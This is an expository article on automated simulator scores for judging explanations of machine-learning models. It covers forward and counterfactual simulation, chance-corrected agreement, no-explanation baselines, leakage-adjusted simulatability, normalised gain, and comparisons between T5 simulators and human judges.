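# Automated simulator scores for explanations: agreement with people and dependence on the simulator

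## What is an automated simulator score, and what would make it valid?

Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make the decisions of machine-learning models understandable to people, use it to score explanations. They consider an explanation useful if an observer predicts the model's outputs better with it than without it. The model being explained is called the task model, and the observer is called the simulator. The first simulators were people. Since 2020, researchers have often used a second model instead, and the resulting score is called an automated simulator score.

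*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a film review which reports that newspaper critics found a film "unfunny and dreadfully boring", then disagrees with them and recommends it. Suppose a classifier that labels reviews positive or negative labels this one negative, and an explanation highlights the words "unfunny" and "boring". An observer who sees only the review would probably guess "positive", because the reviewer recommends the film. After seeing the highlighted words, the observer may suspect that the classifier reacts to harsh adjectives wherever they appear, and guess "negative". That guess counts as correct because simulatability is the share of items on which the simulator (here, the observer) predicts the task model's output, even when that output is wrong. The same simulator's accuracy without the explanation is the no-explanation baseline,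 and the difference between the two accuracies is the simulatability gain.

Explanations can take several forms. Highlighting words is a simple form of feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a weight for its contribution to the output. Concept explanations translate the task model's internal activity into themes people can name, often presented as short lists of typical words, and indicate how much each theme counts towards a decision. Free-text rationales are justifications that a language model writes in ordinary sentences, either after it has answered (post hoc) or as step-by-step reasoning before it answers (chain of thought).

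### What the observer predicts, and when the explanation is in view

The simplest test is to predict the model's output on the same input that the explanation is about. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, called this forward simulation. A person receives an input and an explanation and must name the model's output. The weakness of this design is that many explanations give the answer away. For example, LIME, a widely used attribution method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input, comes with a predicted probability, so a person can read off the output instead of predicting it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, kept this design for free-text rationales but adjusted the score for such leakage.

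Another solution is to test the observer on inputs other than the explained ones. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), participants studied 16 examples with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs on 16 or 32 new ones. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs on the new ones again. These new examples never came with explanations, so participants had to infer a general rule from the explained examples and apply it to the test examples. Hase and Bansal still call this forward simulation, so the term now covers both this design and one in which the observer sees an explanation while predicting.

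Counterfactual simulation lies between them. The observer sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, and then predicts the output on an altered version of the input, such as the film review with "dreadfully boring" softened to "a little slow". Doshi-Velez and Kim originally imagined asking people what they would have to change to get a different output. Hase and Bansal instead asked for predictions on ready-made edits, because that is easier at scale. With language models as task models, the edit usually becomes a follow-up question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. An observer who believes the explanation will expect a yes to "Can penguins fly?", so if the model answers no, the explanation has misled the observer.

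The observer still sees the explanation here, but it was given for a different input, so it cannot state the answer outright, though it can come close. If the model usually gives the same answer to the follow-up as to the original, an observer does well by repeating the original answer and ignoring the explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that many of their participants did this when the follow-up was a near-paraphrase of the original, and that they succeeded before seeing any explanation.

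### Why machines replaced people

Human studies of this kind are slow and often inconclusive. Hase and Bansal collected over 2,100 responses from 32 trained undergraduates, at $15 an hour, to compare five explanation methods on film reviews and on a table of personal incomes. On the film reviews, the methods changed accuracy by between −1.9 and +3.8 percentage points, with margins of error of 9 to 13 points, so the study could not have detected how the five methods truly rank for people. Hase and colleagues had the same problem when three of them acted as the simulator, because their 1,800 responses covered less than 1% of their data.

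Doshi-Velez and Kim noted that measures without human subjects save time and money and avoid the wait for ethics approval. They thought such proxies were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated them. Pruthi and colleagues added that people's preconceptions about the task may make it harder for them to simulate a model, and that this effect may vary from person to person. A simulator model can also train on thousands of examples, while Hase and Bansal's participants saw 16.

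Two kinds of machine have taken over the role of simulator. One is the trained simulator, a model whose weights researchers fit to the task model's outputs. Hase and colleagues trained T5, a pretrained language model, on inputs and explanations together, and chose it because its predictions are uniform in quality across a whole dataset. Pruthi and colleagues used a student model, which sees explanations only during training and must then predict the task model's outputs from inputs alone.

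A prompted simulator is a language model that makes predictions from instructions and examples in its prompt, with no further training. It is cheap to run. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran 24,560 experimental settings through GPT-4o-mini for about $7. They presented the result as an approximation that could motivate later studies with people, not as a replacement for such studies.

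A basic reason for that caution is that a machine may extract something from an explanation that a person would not, or miss something that a person would see at once. Pruthi and colleagues noticed that, in their framework, an "explanation" consisting of all the task model's weights would let a student reach perfect accuracy by copying them, though a person could do nothing with them. They closed this loophole by admitting only explanations in forms that people can read and by using students built differently from the task model, but machines and people may still use the same explanation differently.

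### Three claims behind one word

Researchers do not always check whether a simulator can stand in for people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a separate simulator for each type of explanation and uses the scores to approximate how useful each type is to people. It refers to an "established positive correlation" between simulatability and human evaluation. To support replacing people with a model, it cites Pruthi and colleagues, who deliberately chose a protocol without human subjects. Whether this replacement is sound depends on what the score is meant to represent, and "valid" can mean at least three things.

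- The simulator predicts what people predict, item by item, including the items that people get wrong. This is item-level agreement.
- Explanations raise the simulator's accuracy by as much as they raise people's. The simulatability gains match.
- The simulator puts explanation methods in the same order, from most to least helpful, as people would. This is ranking agreement.

How closely a simulator must agree with people depends on how its scores will be used. A developer choosing between two explanation methods needs only the ranking to match. Claiming that explanations improve users' predictions by ten points requires the size of the gains to match, and identifying the individual explanations that mislead people requires agreement on individual items. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) tested roughly the ranking claim by checking whether its trained simulators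 did relatively well with the explanations that people did well with, and relatively badly with those that people found useless.

A simulator can predict what people predict on nearly every item and still rank methods differently, so item-level agreement is not the strongest of the three. Suppose people and a simulator each make 100 yes-or-no predictions with explanations from method A and another 100 with explanations from method B. The simulator differs from people on only 10 items per method.

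| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| People correct | 70 | 65 |
| People right, simulator wrong | 8 | 2 |
| People wrong, simulator right | 2 | 8 |
| Simulator correct | 64 | 71 |

Agreement between people and the simulator is 90% for both methods, yet people do better with A and the simulator does better with B. The simulator's gains from explanations also differ from people's. If both scored 60 without explanations, people gained 10 points from A and 5 from B, while the simulator gained 4 from A and 11 from B.

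On a yes-or-no item, each disagreement between the simulator and people changes whether the answer counts as correct. At 90% agreement, the simulator's score can therefore be up to 10 points above or below people's, and the gap between two methods can shift by up to 20. The simulator is certain to rank the two methods as people do only if people's own gap is wider than 20 points. Real gaps are narrower. In Hase and Bansal's study, the best and worst of the five methods were less than 6 points apart on film reviews and about 11 apart on the income data, so a simulator with 90% agreement could in principle have put all five in any order. The risk depends largely on whether the disagreements shift every method's score in the same direction. If they lower two methods' scores equally, the order of the two doesn't change.

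A correct ranking also doesn't imply agreement on individual items. A simulator could match people's accuracy exactly, with 70% for A and 65% for B, and so rank the two correctly, while being right on largely different items. In the extreme case, it would match people's predictions on only 40% of the items for A and 30% for B.

### Reading the statistics

Raw agreement has a further flaw, which is that some of it comes for free. If two observers each answer "positive" nine times in ten, without looking at the items, they will still agree on about 82% of them. Chance-corrected agreement removes this part. The usual statistic, kappa, takes the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, and divides it by the most that could have been gained over chance:

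κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, explains that a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Cohen's kappa, the version most common in simulator studies, calculates the agreement expected by chance from how often each observer gives each answer. An observed agreement of 90% yields a kappa of 0.80 if both observers say "positive" half the time, but only 0.44 if both say it nine times in ten. Even a good kappa does not guarantee that a simulator ranks methods correctly. The simulator in the table could have a kappa of 0.80 for both methods and would still reverse their order.

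Kappa is best judged against how well people agree with one another, and in simulation tasks they often don't agree very well. Chen and colleagues gave each follow-up question to three annotators who had passed a qualifying exam, and found only moderate agreement on one dataset and fair agreement on the other. In one example, a model compares the lifespans of monkeys and humans to explain why monkeys do not outlive humans, and the follow-up asks whether turtles outlive sharks. Some annotators thought the explanation showed how the model would reason about the follow-up, and others thought it didn't because it mentioned neither animal, so there was no single human prediction for a simulator to match.

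Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Ordinary correlation is highest when the paired scores lie on a straight upward line, and it is unaffected by a constant offset. A simulator that scored every method 20 points higher than people did would therefore correlate perfectly with them. Rank correlation, commonly Spearman's, also ignores the sizes of the scores and compares only their order. It ranges from 1 for identical orders, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for reversed orders.

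When only a handful of methods are compared, a high rank correlation between the simulator's ranking and people's is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. If the simulator ranks five methods as people do but swaps the top two, the correlation is 0.9 even though the simulator gets the best method wrong. About 4% of random orderings of five methods would match people's ranking at least as well.

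What a correlation shows also depends on what is compared. A correlation across explanation methods helps test whether a simulator ranks those methods as people do. Hase and colleagues instead calculated theirs across 600 individual data points, comparing the explanation's effect on the simulator with its effect on a human reader for the same example. Their correlation measures agreement on individual examples, so it leaves open whether the simulator and people would rank methods alike.

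### Agreement with people is not faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the task model reached its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing faithfulness from how convincing or useful people find an explanation. They illustrate the difference with a hypothetical system that explains a text classifier by highlighting words. The system highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when the classifier is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the classifier, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how it decides.

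The same trick would work in a simulation test with two classes. An observer who can judge a review's true sentiment can simply predict the opposite label when commas are highlighted. These explanations would greatly improve people's predictions, and might improve a language model's too. The simulator could then be valid in all three senses even though the explanations were wholly unfaithful. Conversely, Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of it, but no person could predict anything from them.

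Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) connect the two standards more closely in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs, and they treat the gain in prediction as a measure of faithfulness. In their example, a model diagnoses heart disease in one of two patients who differ only in age. A faithful explanation of either answer should mention age, and reading it should help an observer predict the model's answer for the other patient. This is a reasonable requirement for explanations that people can read, but Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation marks show that an explanation can improve prediction without being faithful. Mayne and colleagues grant that improved prediction alone does not confirm that an explanation contains the model's real criteria, so they ran a further comparison with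 explanations written by other models. Hong and Roth also found that participants and language models predicted somewhat better with explanations, but they do not claim that the explanations are faithful, since an explanation may help people predict a model even if it was made up after the fact.

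## How is the simulator's prior knowledge subtracted from the score?

A simulator can predict a model's outputs well without learning anything about the model. Hase and colleagues tested explanations on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Their task models got about 88% of the pairs right, so an observer who could solve every pair would predict about 88% of the outputs without an explanation. The simulator's existing knowledge of the task is called its task prior, and raw accuracy counts correct predictions that come from this prior as if they came from the explanation. The simulator in that study scored between 93% and 100% with every kind of explanation, including one kind that turned out to do more harm than good when the researchers corrected the score.

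Raw accuracy credits label leakage too, when the simulator merely reads the output off the explanation.

One way to control for the task prior is to choose items on which it doesn't help. Pruthi and colleagues did this in a small study with people. Their sentiment classifier labeled 93.5% of reviews correctly, so they picked equal numbers of reviews that it got right and wrong. A participant who judged every review correctly would then predict the classifier's output only half the time, which is no better than chance. Most researchers instead leave their items unchanged and subtract the prior.

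### The no-explanation baseline

The simplest correction is the simulatability gain, which is the simulator's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. Everything else the simulator sees should stay the same, including the task model's original answer when the questions are counterfactual. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) gives the simulator this answer in both phases of its test and adds the explanation only in the second, so the answer cannot account for the gain.

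Leaving the original answer out of the baseline can change the result a great deal. Mayne and colleagues normally include it, but they also tried a baseline in which the simulator saw only the follow-up question. The smallest Qwen 3 model had the least helpful explanations of all 18 models tested under the normal baseline, but the largest gain in its family under the question-only one. This model gives nearly the same answer to everything, so a simulator that sees one answer can predict most of the others. Under the question-only baseline, the information from that answer is counted as the explanation's contribution.

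Trained simulators need a different precaution. A simulator that is always given explanations during training comes to depend on them, so its accuracy drops when they are missing. Hase and colleagues found that such a simulator, when given only inputs, did worse than a model trained on inputs alone. This makes the baseline too low, which overstates the gain from explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* avoids the problem by training a second simulator on the same examples without explanations, and reports the plain difference between the two.

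Even a fair baseline applies only to the simulator it was measured on. In one of Pruthi and colleagues' question-answering experiments, explanations raised the student's score by 7.9 points with 250 training examples and by 2.9 points with 4,000. With 16,000 examples the benefit disappeared, because the student had learned the same things from the outputs. Mayne and colleagues saw a similar pattern among prompted simulators. Explanations raised Qwen3-32B's score from 65.0% to 76.9%, but raised the stronger Gemini 3 Flash's score only from 79.4% to 84.2%, on a smaller sample of items.

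When the score is used to stand in for people, it matters that the subtraction removes what the simulator already knew rather than what a person would have known. An explanation that contains nothing new to a strong simulator would have a measured gain of zero, even if a person would learn something from it.

The baseline also reflects the simulator's biases. When the task model gave the same answer to the follow-up as to the original, Mayne and colleagues' five simulators wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without explanations and in 12% to 20% with them. Part of the measured gain therefore comes from correcting a bias in the simulator. People may not share that bias, since Hong and Roth's participants leaned toward predicting no change.

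The plain difference can also be negative, which raw accuracy would not show. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022), a model scored 57.0% from the questions alone and 43.9% when it also saw generated rationales, a difference of −13.1 points. The paper suggests that a score adjusted for leakage might be a better measure, but leaves this to future work.

Leakage is the main thing the plain difference misses. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *RORA* on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that each require several facts. They used a variant of the plain difference. As *REV* (2022) explains, this variant takes the correct answer as the target instead of a task model's output, and it makes no allowance for leakage. Human-written lists of relevant facts gained 13.8 points. When the researchers added a sentence such as "The answer is True" to the same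 facts, the gain rose to 40.6 points. The added sentence alone also gained 40.6 points.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues designed leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) to find out whether an explanation helps for any reason besides leaking the answer. They do not treat leakage as a fault. They estimate that about 85% of human explanations leak the answer on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and about 97% on SNLI.

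The simulator makes three predictions for each item: one from the input and explanation together, one from the input alone and one from the explanation alone. Let *a*, *b* and *k* stand for these three predictions, each equal to 1 if it matches the task model's output and 0 if it doesn't. The third prediction is the leakage test. If the simulator can name the output without seeing the input (*k* = 1), the explanation counts as leaking. The score is then

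LAS₀ = average of (*a* − *b*) over the non-leaking items

LAS₁ = average of (*a* − *b*) over the leaking items

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Each group counts for half, however many items it contains. Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak and 20 do not.

| | Items | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 85% | 95% | +10 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 60% | 40% | −20 |
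| All items | 100 | 80% | 84% | +4 |

The plain gain is +4 points, because the simulator gets 8 more of the leaking items right and 4 fewer of the others. LAS averages the 10-point rise in accuracy on leaking items and the 20-point fall on the others, which gives (10 − 20) / 2 = −5. The explanations help where they give the answer away and mislead the simulator where they don't, but the plain gain hides this harm because leaking items are so common.

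One T5 model makes all three predictions. Hase and colleagues trained it to predict from partial examples by randomly deleting the whole input from some training examples and the whole explanation from others. For SNLI, they gave 40% of the training weight to complete examples, 40% to inputs alone and 20% to explanations alone. For CommonsenseQA, they split the weight equally between complete examples and inputs alone. The leakage test on CommonsenseQA therefore relies on predictions from explanations alone, which the simulator was not trained to make.

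They compared human explanations with explanations from four generators, all built from T5. The generators differ in whether one model both answers and explains or separate models do the two jobs, and in whether the generator writes the explanation to fit a given answer or from the question alone. The results on CommonsenseQA, with 95% margins of error, were as follows.

| Source of the explanations | Accuracy with explanation | LAS |
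|---|---|---|
| People | 90.11% | 14.73 ± 3.84 |
| Separate models, written to fit an answer (ST-RA) | 88.53% | 10.32 ± 3.39 |
| Separate models, written from the question (ST-RE) | 82.21% | 3.76 ± 1.83 |
| One model, written to fit its answer (MT-RA) | 92.31% | −1.31 ± 4.04 |
| One model, written from the question (MT-RE) | 81.05% | −7.07 ± 3.59 |

MT-RA beats the human explanations on raw accuracy, but on LAS it is about 16 points behind them and no better than having no explanation. The comparison is imperfect because the simulator in the first row predicts the answers that people chose, while the other rows concern four different models. However, the gap is much too wide to be chance, and it remained when the researchers retrained everything twice with new random seeds. Human explanations scored between 14.73 and 16.16 across the three runs. MT-RA's scores varied more (−1.31, 0.32 and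 6.33), so its rank among the generators is far less certain than its gap from the human explanations.

On SNLI, the results for MT-RA's explanations and people's were closer. The simulator's accuracy was 99.97% with MT-RA's explanations and 98.36% with people's, and the LAS was 4.34 and 4.31 respectively. MT-RE had a LAS of −15.83. Hase and colleagues attributed its low scores to its non-leaking explanations, which tended to mislead the simulator. Two further runs gave −5.55 and −4.66, still negative but about two thirds smaller in magnitude.

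### Objections to LAS

Weighting the two groups equally makes each item in a small group count for much more. If 97% of explanations leak, as human-written ones did on SNLI, each non-leaking item counts for about 32 times as much as a leaking one. Equal weighting also makes the score noisier. If the explanation's effect varies as much from item to item in one group as in the other, the margin of error for LAS at 97% leakage is about three times that of the plain difference. The effect shows in Hase and colleagues' results on nearly 10,000 SNLI development items, where the margin was 0.90 points for ST-RE but 8.59 for MT-RA, whose LAS was only 2.70.

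LAS also scores explanations as if exactly half of them leaked, whereas a user who reads the real explanations gets the plain gain. LAS is better suited to comparing generators that leak at different rates, but even then the leaking group contains different items for each generator. Hase and colleagues noticed that ST-RE's explanations tended to leak on items that were already easy to predict, where little gain was possible.

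The leakage test depends on the simulator's own predictions. When there are three possible outputs and the explanation gives no hint of the right one, the simulator will still guess it about a third of the time, and the test will then count the explanation as leaking. In one CommonsenseQA example, the question is which place would have more than just a kosher restaurant, and the explanation is "kosher restaurant is not in new york city". The simulator predicted the answer, New York City, from the explanation alone, but a human judge given the same test did not. The researchers and the simulator disagreed about leakage on roughly a fifth of the items that the researchers checked by hand.

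Hase and colleagues tested whether the sharp cut-off between leaking and non-leaking explanations matters. They replaced it with the simulator's estimated probability of the output, sorted the explanations into between 2 and 100 bands, and averaged across the bands. Scores typically moved by less than a point, and the ranking of methods almost always stayed the same. The sharp cut-off therefore makes little difference, but the probabilities still come from the same simulator. In *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) object in general to scores that depend on the simulator, because a different simulator could give a different score for the same task model and explanation.

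The most serious objection is that the averaging may fail when most explanations leak. Pruthi and colleagues raised it first. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and LAS is undefined. They point out that if all but one leak, the score can be misleadingly high. By the formula, that single item can move LAS by 50 points in either direction. Sia and colleagues repeat the concern and test LAS on a version of SNLI in which a picture replaces the first sentence. They generated one set of explanations from the full item and another from the label alone. The label-only explanations can say almost nothing about the item, but they earned a LAS of 6.8 points, against 4.7 for the full-item explanations. The gap is small, but a sound measure should have scored the full-item explanations much higher.

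Jiang and colleagues found a much larger failure. On StrategyQA, LAS was undefined for any rationale with the answer attached, because the simulator classed every one as leaking. On CommonsenseQA, a bare statement of the answer got the highest LAS, 50.6 points, while careful human explanations got 36.5. The formula allows this because averaging stops the leaking group from outweighing the other, but the simulator still gets full credit within the leaking group for reading off the answer.

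Their own method, RORA, tries to remove the leak instead of averaging over it. A small model finds the words in a rationale that give away the answer, and a second model rewrites those words to suit other answers. The researchers train the simulator on both the original and rewritten versions, with a penalty for relying on anything that differs between them. The score is the increase in the log-probability that the simulator assigns to the answer. On StrategyQA, the human-written facts scored 0.115, the same facts with the answer attached scored 0.119, and the bare answer scored 0.038. These results are close to the desired pattern. The method still relies on a model to identify leaks, and too strong a penalty pushes every score towards zero.

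### Normalised gain

A separate problem affects every score based on a difference. If the simulator is right 95% of the time without an explanation, the best possible explanation can add only 5 points. Hase and colleagues warned for this reason that LAS scores on different datasets are not directly comparable. Mayne and colleagues' solution is to divide the gain by the most that it could have been:

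normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The adjusted score is the share of the simulator's errors that the explanations remove. It is 1 if they eliminate all errors, 0 if they leave the total unchanged and negative if they increase it. The formula has the same form as kappa, with the no-explanation baseline in place of chance agreement.

Normalising can reverse which of two models scores higher. Suppose one model's explanations raise the simulator's accuracy from 50% to 70% and another's raise it from 80% to 90%. The first model has the larger raw gain, 20 points against 10, but the second has the larger normalised gain, because its explanations remove 10 of 20 errors (0.50) and the first model's remove 20 of 50 (0.40). Both measures are valid, since the raw gain is the number of mistakes prevented per hundred predictions and the normalised gain shows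 how close the explanations come to giving the simulator all the information it lacked.

Mayne and colleagues measured plain and normalised gains for 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, averaging the results over five simulators. Plain gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points and normalised gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. Some pairs of models ranked in a different order under the two measures.

| Task model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Plain gain | Normalised gain |
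|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 10.0 | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 7.8 | 30.8% |

These reversals all fall within the margins of error. The baselines for the 18 models lie between 64% and 75%, so normalising changes their ranking little, and the rankings with and without it correlate at about 0.93. Normalising matters more when baselines are far apart, as they are between simulators. Qwen3-32B's plain gain was about two and a half times Gemini 3 Flash's, but after normalising the gains are roughly 34% for Qwen3-32B and 23% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash's higher baseline therefore explains much of the difference between them, but not all of it.

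The score becomes unstable as the baseline nears 100%, and Mayne and colleagues caution that the choice of simulator, questions and dataset is critical for this reason. With 1,000 items, five more predictions that are correct by chance add 0.01 to the normalised gain if the baseline is 50%, but 0.25 if it is 98%. The score also cannot go above 1 but can fall well below −1. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% scores −1, and a fall from 90% to 50% scores −4. Averages can hide such falls. Gemma 3 12B had a normalised gain of 33.7% overall but −30.4% on a set of moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare.

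Dividing by the distance to 100% assumes that perfect prediction is possible, which it isn't if the task model's answers vary. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get "yes" on one run and "no" on the next. If a model's answer to a question is "yes" 80% of the time, no simulator can be right more than 80% of the time on average, however good the explanation. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit by running two models repeatedly and scoring an ideal simulator that always predicts the model's most common answer to each question. Its normalised gain would be 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B.

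The actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9%, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall. It does affect the comparison between the two models, though, because Qwen3-32B's explanations closed about 46% of the attainable gap and Gemma's only about 38%. Mayne and colleagues say that a fully faithful explanation should mention the model's uncertainty, but report that they never saw one that did. Even if one did, the simulator could do no better than predict the more likely answer.

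Normalising does not correct for leakage. In the earlier example of 80 leaking and 20 non-leaking items, accuracy rose from 80% to 84%, a normalised gain of 0.20, while LAS was −5 points. Applying both corrections still gives a result with the opposite sign to LAS. Normalising within each group gives 0.67 for the leaking items and −0.50 for the others, and the average is slightly positive. Mayne and colleagues instead rely on counterfactual questions to limit leakage.

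Researchers have not agreed on one correction. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses the normalised gain. It also tries to keep the task prior out of the predictions by telling the simulator to predict the other model's behaviour rather than answer the question itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which appeared two months later, still uses the plain difference.

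### When the gain is close to zero

All these scores compare the simulator's accuracy before and after it receives the explanation. A gain near zero can mean that the explanation was uninformative, that it only repeated information the simulator already had, or that the simulator ignored it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that prompted language models can ignore explanations.

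The score may also be zero because the explanations helped on some items and hurt on others. In a sample of 600 items that Hase and colleagues checked by hand, the explanation turned 159 wrong predictions into right ones and 85 right predictions into wrong ones. The researchers had balanced this sample across different outcomes, so the proportions are not typical, but they show that a modest net gain can hide many changes in both directions. Counting the changes in each direction separately would reveal whether they had cancelled out.

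Subtracting the simulator's prior knowledge would not distinguish an uninformative explanation from one the simulator ignores, because the predictions stay the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the explanation, for instance by giving the simulator a false one, and see whether the predictions change.

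## Do trained simulators agree with people?

In 2020, Hase and colleagues compared their T5 simulator with people. Three of the researchers did the simulator's task themselves on 600 items from CommonsenseQA and SNLI. Some items came with a person's answer and explanation, and the others with those of ST-RA, the best-scoring of the four generators. For each item, one researcher saw only the input, another saw only the explanation and the third saw both, and each guessed the answer. They used the 1,800 responses to measure the two quantities behind LAS for human observers: whether an explanation leaks the answer, and whether seeing it affects if the observer guesses correctly.

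The simulator and the researchers agreed fairly well about leakage.

| | People: not leaking | People: leaking |
|---|---|---|
| T5: not leaking | 127 | 87 |
| T5: leaking | 45 | 341 |

T5 and the researchers gave the same verdict on 468 of the 600 items, or 78%. T5 classed 64% of the explanations as leaking and the researchers classed 71%, so they would have agreed on about 56% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.78 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.50. The published rank correlation is 0.53, but the table gives 0.51.

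In two thirds of the disagreements, a person could name the answer from the explanation but T5 could not. These errors matter for LAS because half of the score comes from the non-leaking group. T5 put 214 explanations in that group, and 87 of them (41%) leaked the answer to a human reader.

Simulators and people agreed much less on whether an explanation helped. In the next table, "helped" means the prediction was wrong without the explanation and right with it, and "hurt" means the reverse.

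| | People: hurt | People: no change | People: helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5: hurt | 23 | 56 | 6 |
| T5: no change | 29 | 278 | 49 |
| T5: helped | 5 | 104 | 50 |

T5 and the researchers agreed on 351 items, or 58.5%. They would have agreed on about 49% by chance, so kappa was only 0.18. A simulator that recorded "no change" for every item would have matched the researchers on 438 items, or 73%. The rank correlation was 0.29, which Hase and colleagues call moderate.

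The same table shows that explanations helped T5 on 159 items and hurt it on 85, a net gain of 12.3 points. They helped people on 105 items and hurt them on 57, a net gain of 8 points. Explanations helped both on average, but people gained about a third less.

### Where T5 and the researchers disagreed

Explanations rarely changed T5's and people's results in opposite directions. T5's result changed on 244 items. On these items, people's result changed in the same direction on 73, in the opposite direction on 11, and not at all on 160.

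Hase and colleagues give two reasons for the zeros. First, a person could sometimes answer from the input alone. One question is where John found his old water hose, given that it was near his car. T5 answered correctly only when given the explanation that "garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses", whereas the researchers were right with or without it. Second, some explanations made T5 answer wrongly but did not mislead a person. One SNLI item compares "taking a break to watch some TV" with "taking a neverending break", and the human-written explanation is that some TV is not enough for a never-ending break. Adding this explanation changed T5's answer from right to wrong, but the researchers' result stayed the same.

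Part of the shrinkage probably comes from the sampling. Balancing the 600 items across T5's different outcomes over-represented those on which its prediction flipped. Some of those flips are due to chance, and a second T5 model trained from a different random seed would not repeat all of them either. Scoring such a model on the same items would have shown how much of the gap comes from differences between the model and people, but the published comparison has no such control.

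The human scores are noisy too. Because no researcher saw an item twice, the "gain" on each item compares one person's guess with another's. The researchers matched the human label only 70% of the time on SNLI and 72% on CommonsenseQA, so two of them could easily differ for reasons unrelated to the explanation. With one person in each role, we also can't measure how well people would have agreed with one another. A kappa of 0.18 is low, but the highest value any simulator could have reached is unknown and may be well below 1.

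Given the input and the explanation, the researchers predicted people's answers better than T5 did, while T5 predicted ST-RA's answers better than the researchers did. The accuracies differed by 12.83 points on average. Hase and colleagues call this pragmatic drift, a term from research on games in which a listener must identify what a speaker is describing. Drift occurs when a model listener and a human listener hear the same speaker and one does better than the other.

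Training explains some of this. T5 had trained on thousands of answers like those it had to predict, while the researchers had no training period. But T5 had also trained on people's answers, and it still predicted those less well than the researchers did.

The drift bears on a main finding of the LAS study, that ST-RA's explanations are about as helpful as human ones. ST-RA and the simulator that scored its explanations were both built from T5. Subtracting the no-explanation baseline removes what T5 could already predict from the input, but not any advantage a T5 simulator may have in using another T5 model's explanations. A separate human LAS for each source of explanations would have tested this, but Hase and colleagues pooled the two sources because the trends looked similar.

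The study also could not test whether people would rank the generators in the same order as T5, because it included only ST-RA. Nobody tested with human simulators whether MT-RE's explanations mislead people, although its negative LAS implies that they do.

### Why the crowd's ratings tracked leakage

In a second comparison, Hase and colleagues had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rate explanations for 200 examples from each dataset on a scale from 1 to 5. Each example came with five unlabelled explanations in random order, one from each generator and one from a person. The researchers picked out some explanations that plainly contradicted the answers they were meant to explain and discarded the responses of workers who had rated these too highly, which left 902 ratings.

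The averages below group the explanations by what they did to T5's prediction.

| | Hurt T5 | No change | Helped T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, leaking | 2.39 | 2.65 | 2.58 |
| CommonsenseQA, non-leaking | 2.31 | 2.40 | 2.28 |
| SNLI, leaking | 2.96 | 3.25 | 3.18 |
| SNLI, non-leaking | 2.78 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

In all four rows, explanations that helped T5 got slightly lower ratings than explanations that made no difference. The margins of error are wide enough for this to be chance, but there is no sign that ratings rise with helpfulness, as one would expect if ratings and LAS measured the same thing. Leaking explanations got higher ratings than non-leaking ones in every column. In a regression, the best predictor of a rating on both datasets was whether T5 could name the answer from the explanation alone, which went with ratings about 0.2 points higher on CommonsenseQA and 0.3 on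 SNLI.

This is less damaging to LAS than it looks, because rating an explanation is a different task from simulating a model. The workers could see the answer and had to rate whether the explanation told them why someone had picked it, giving low marks to explanations that supported a different answer. An explanation that clearly supports one answer usually also lets a reader guess that answer, so the design of the task makes high ratings and leakage likely to go together. The workers also never had to predict anything without the explanation, so their ratings could not separate what they learned from it from what they already knew.

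Pruthi and colleagues raised a related objection to asking users which explanations they prefer. Users can judge whether highlighted words match their own intuition about a review, but not whether those words caused the model's decision. To learn how well people simulate a model, researchers have to ask them to predict its decisions.

### Students that see explanations only in training

Pruthi and colleagues compared methods rather than single items. They trained one student on the outputs and explanations of the task model (the teacher), and a second student on the same outputs alone. The first student sees explanations only in training, so if it predicts better, it must have learned something from them that carries over to new inputs.

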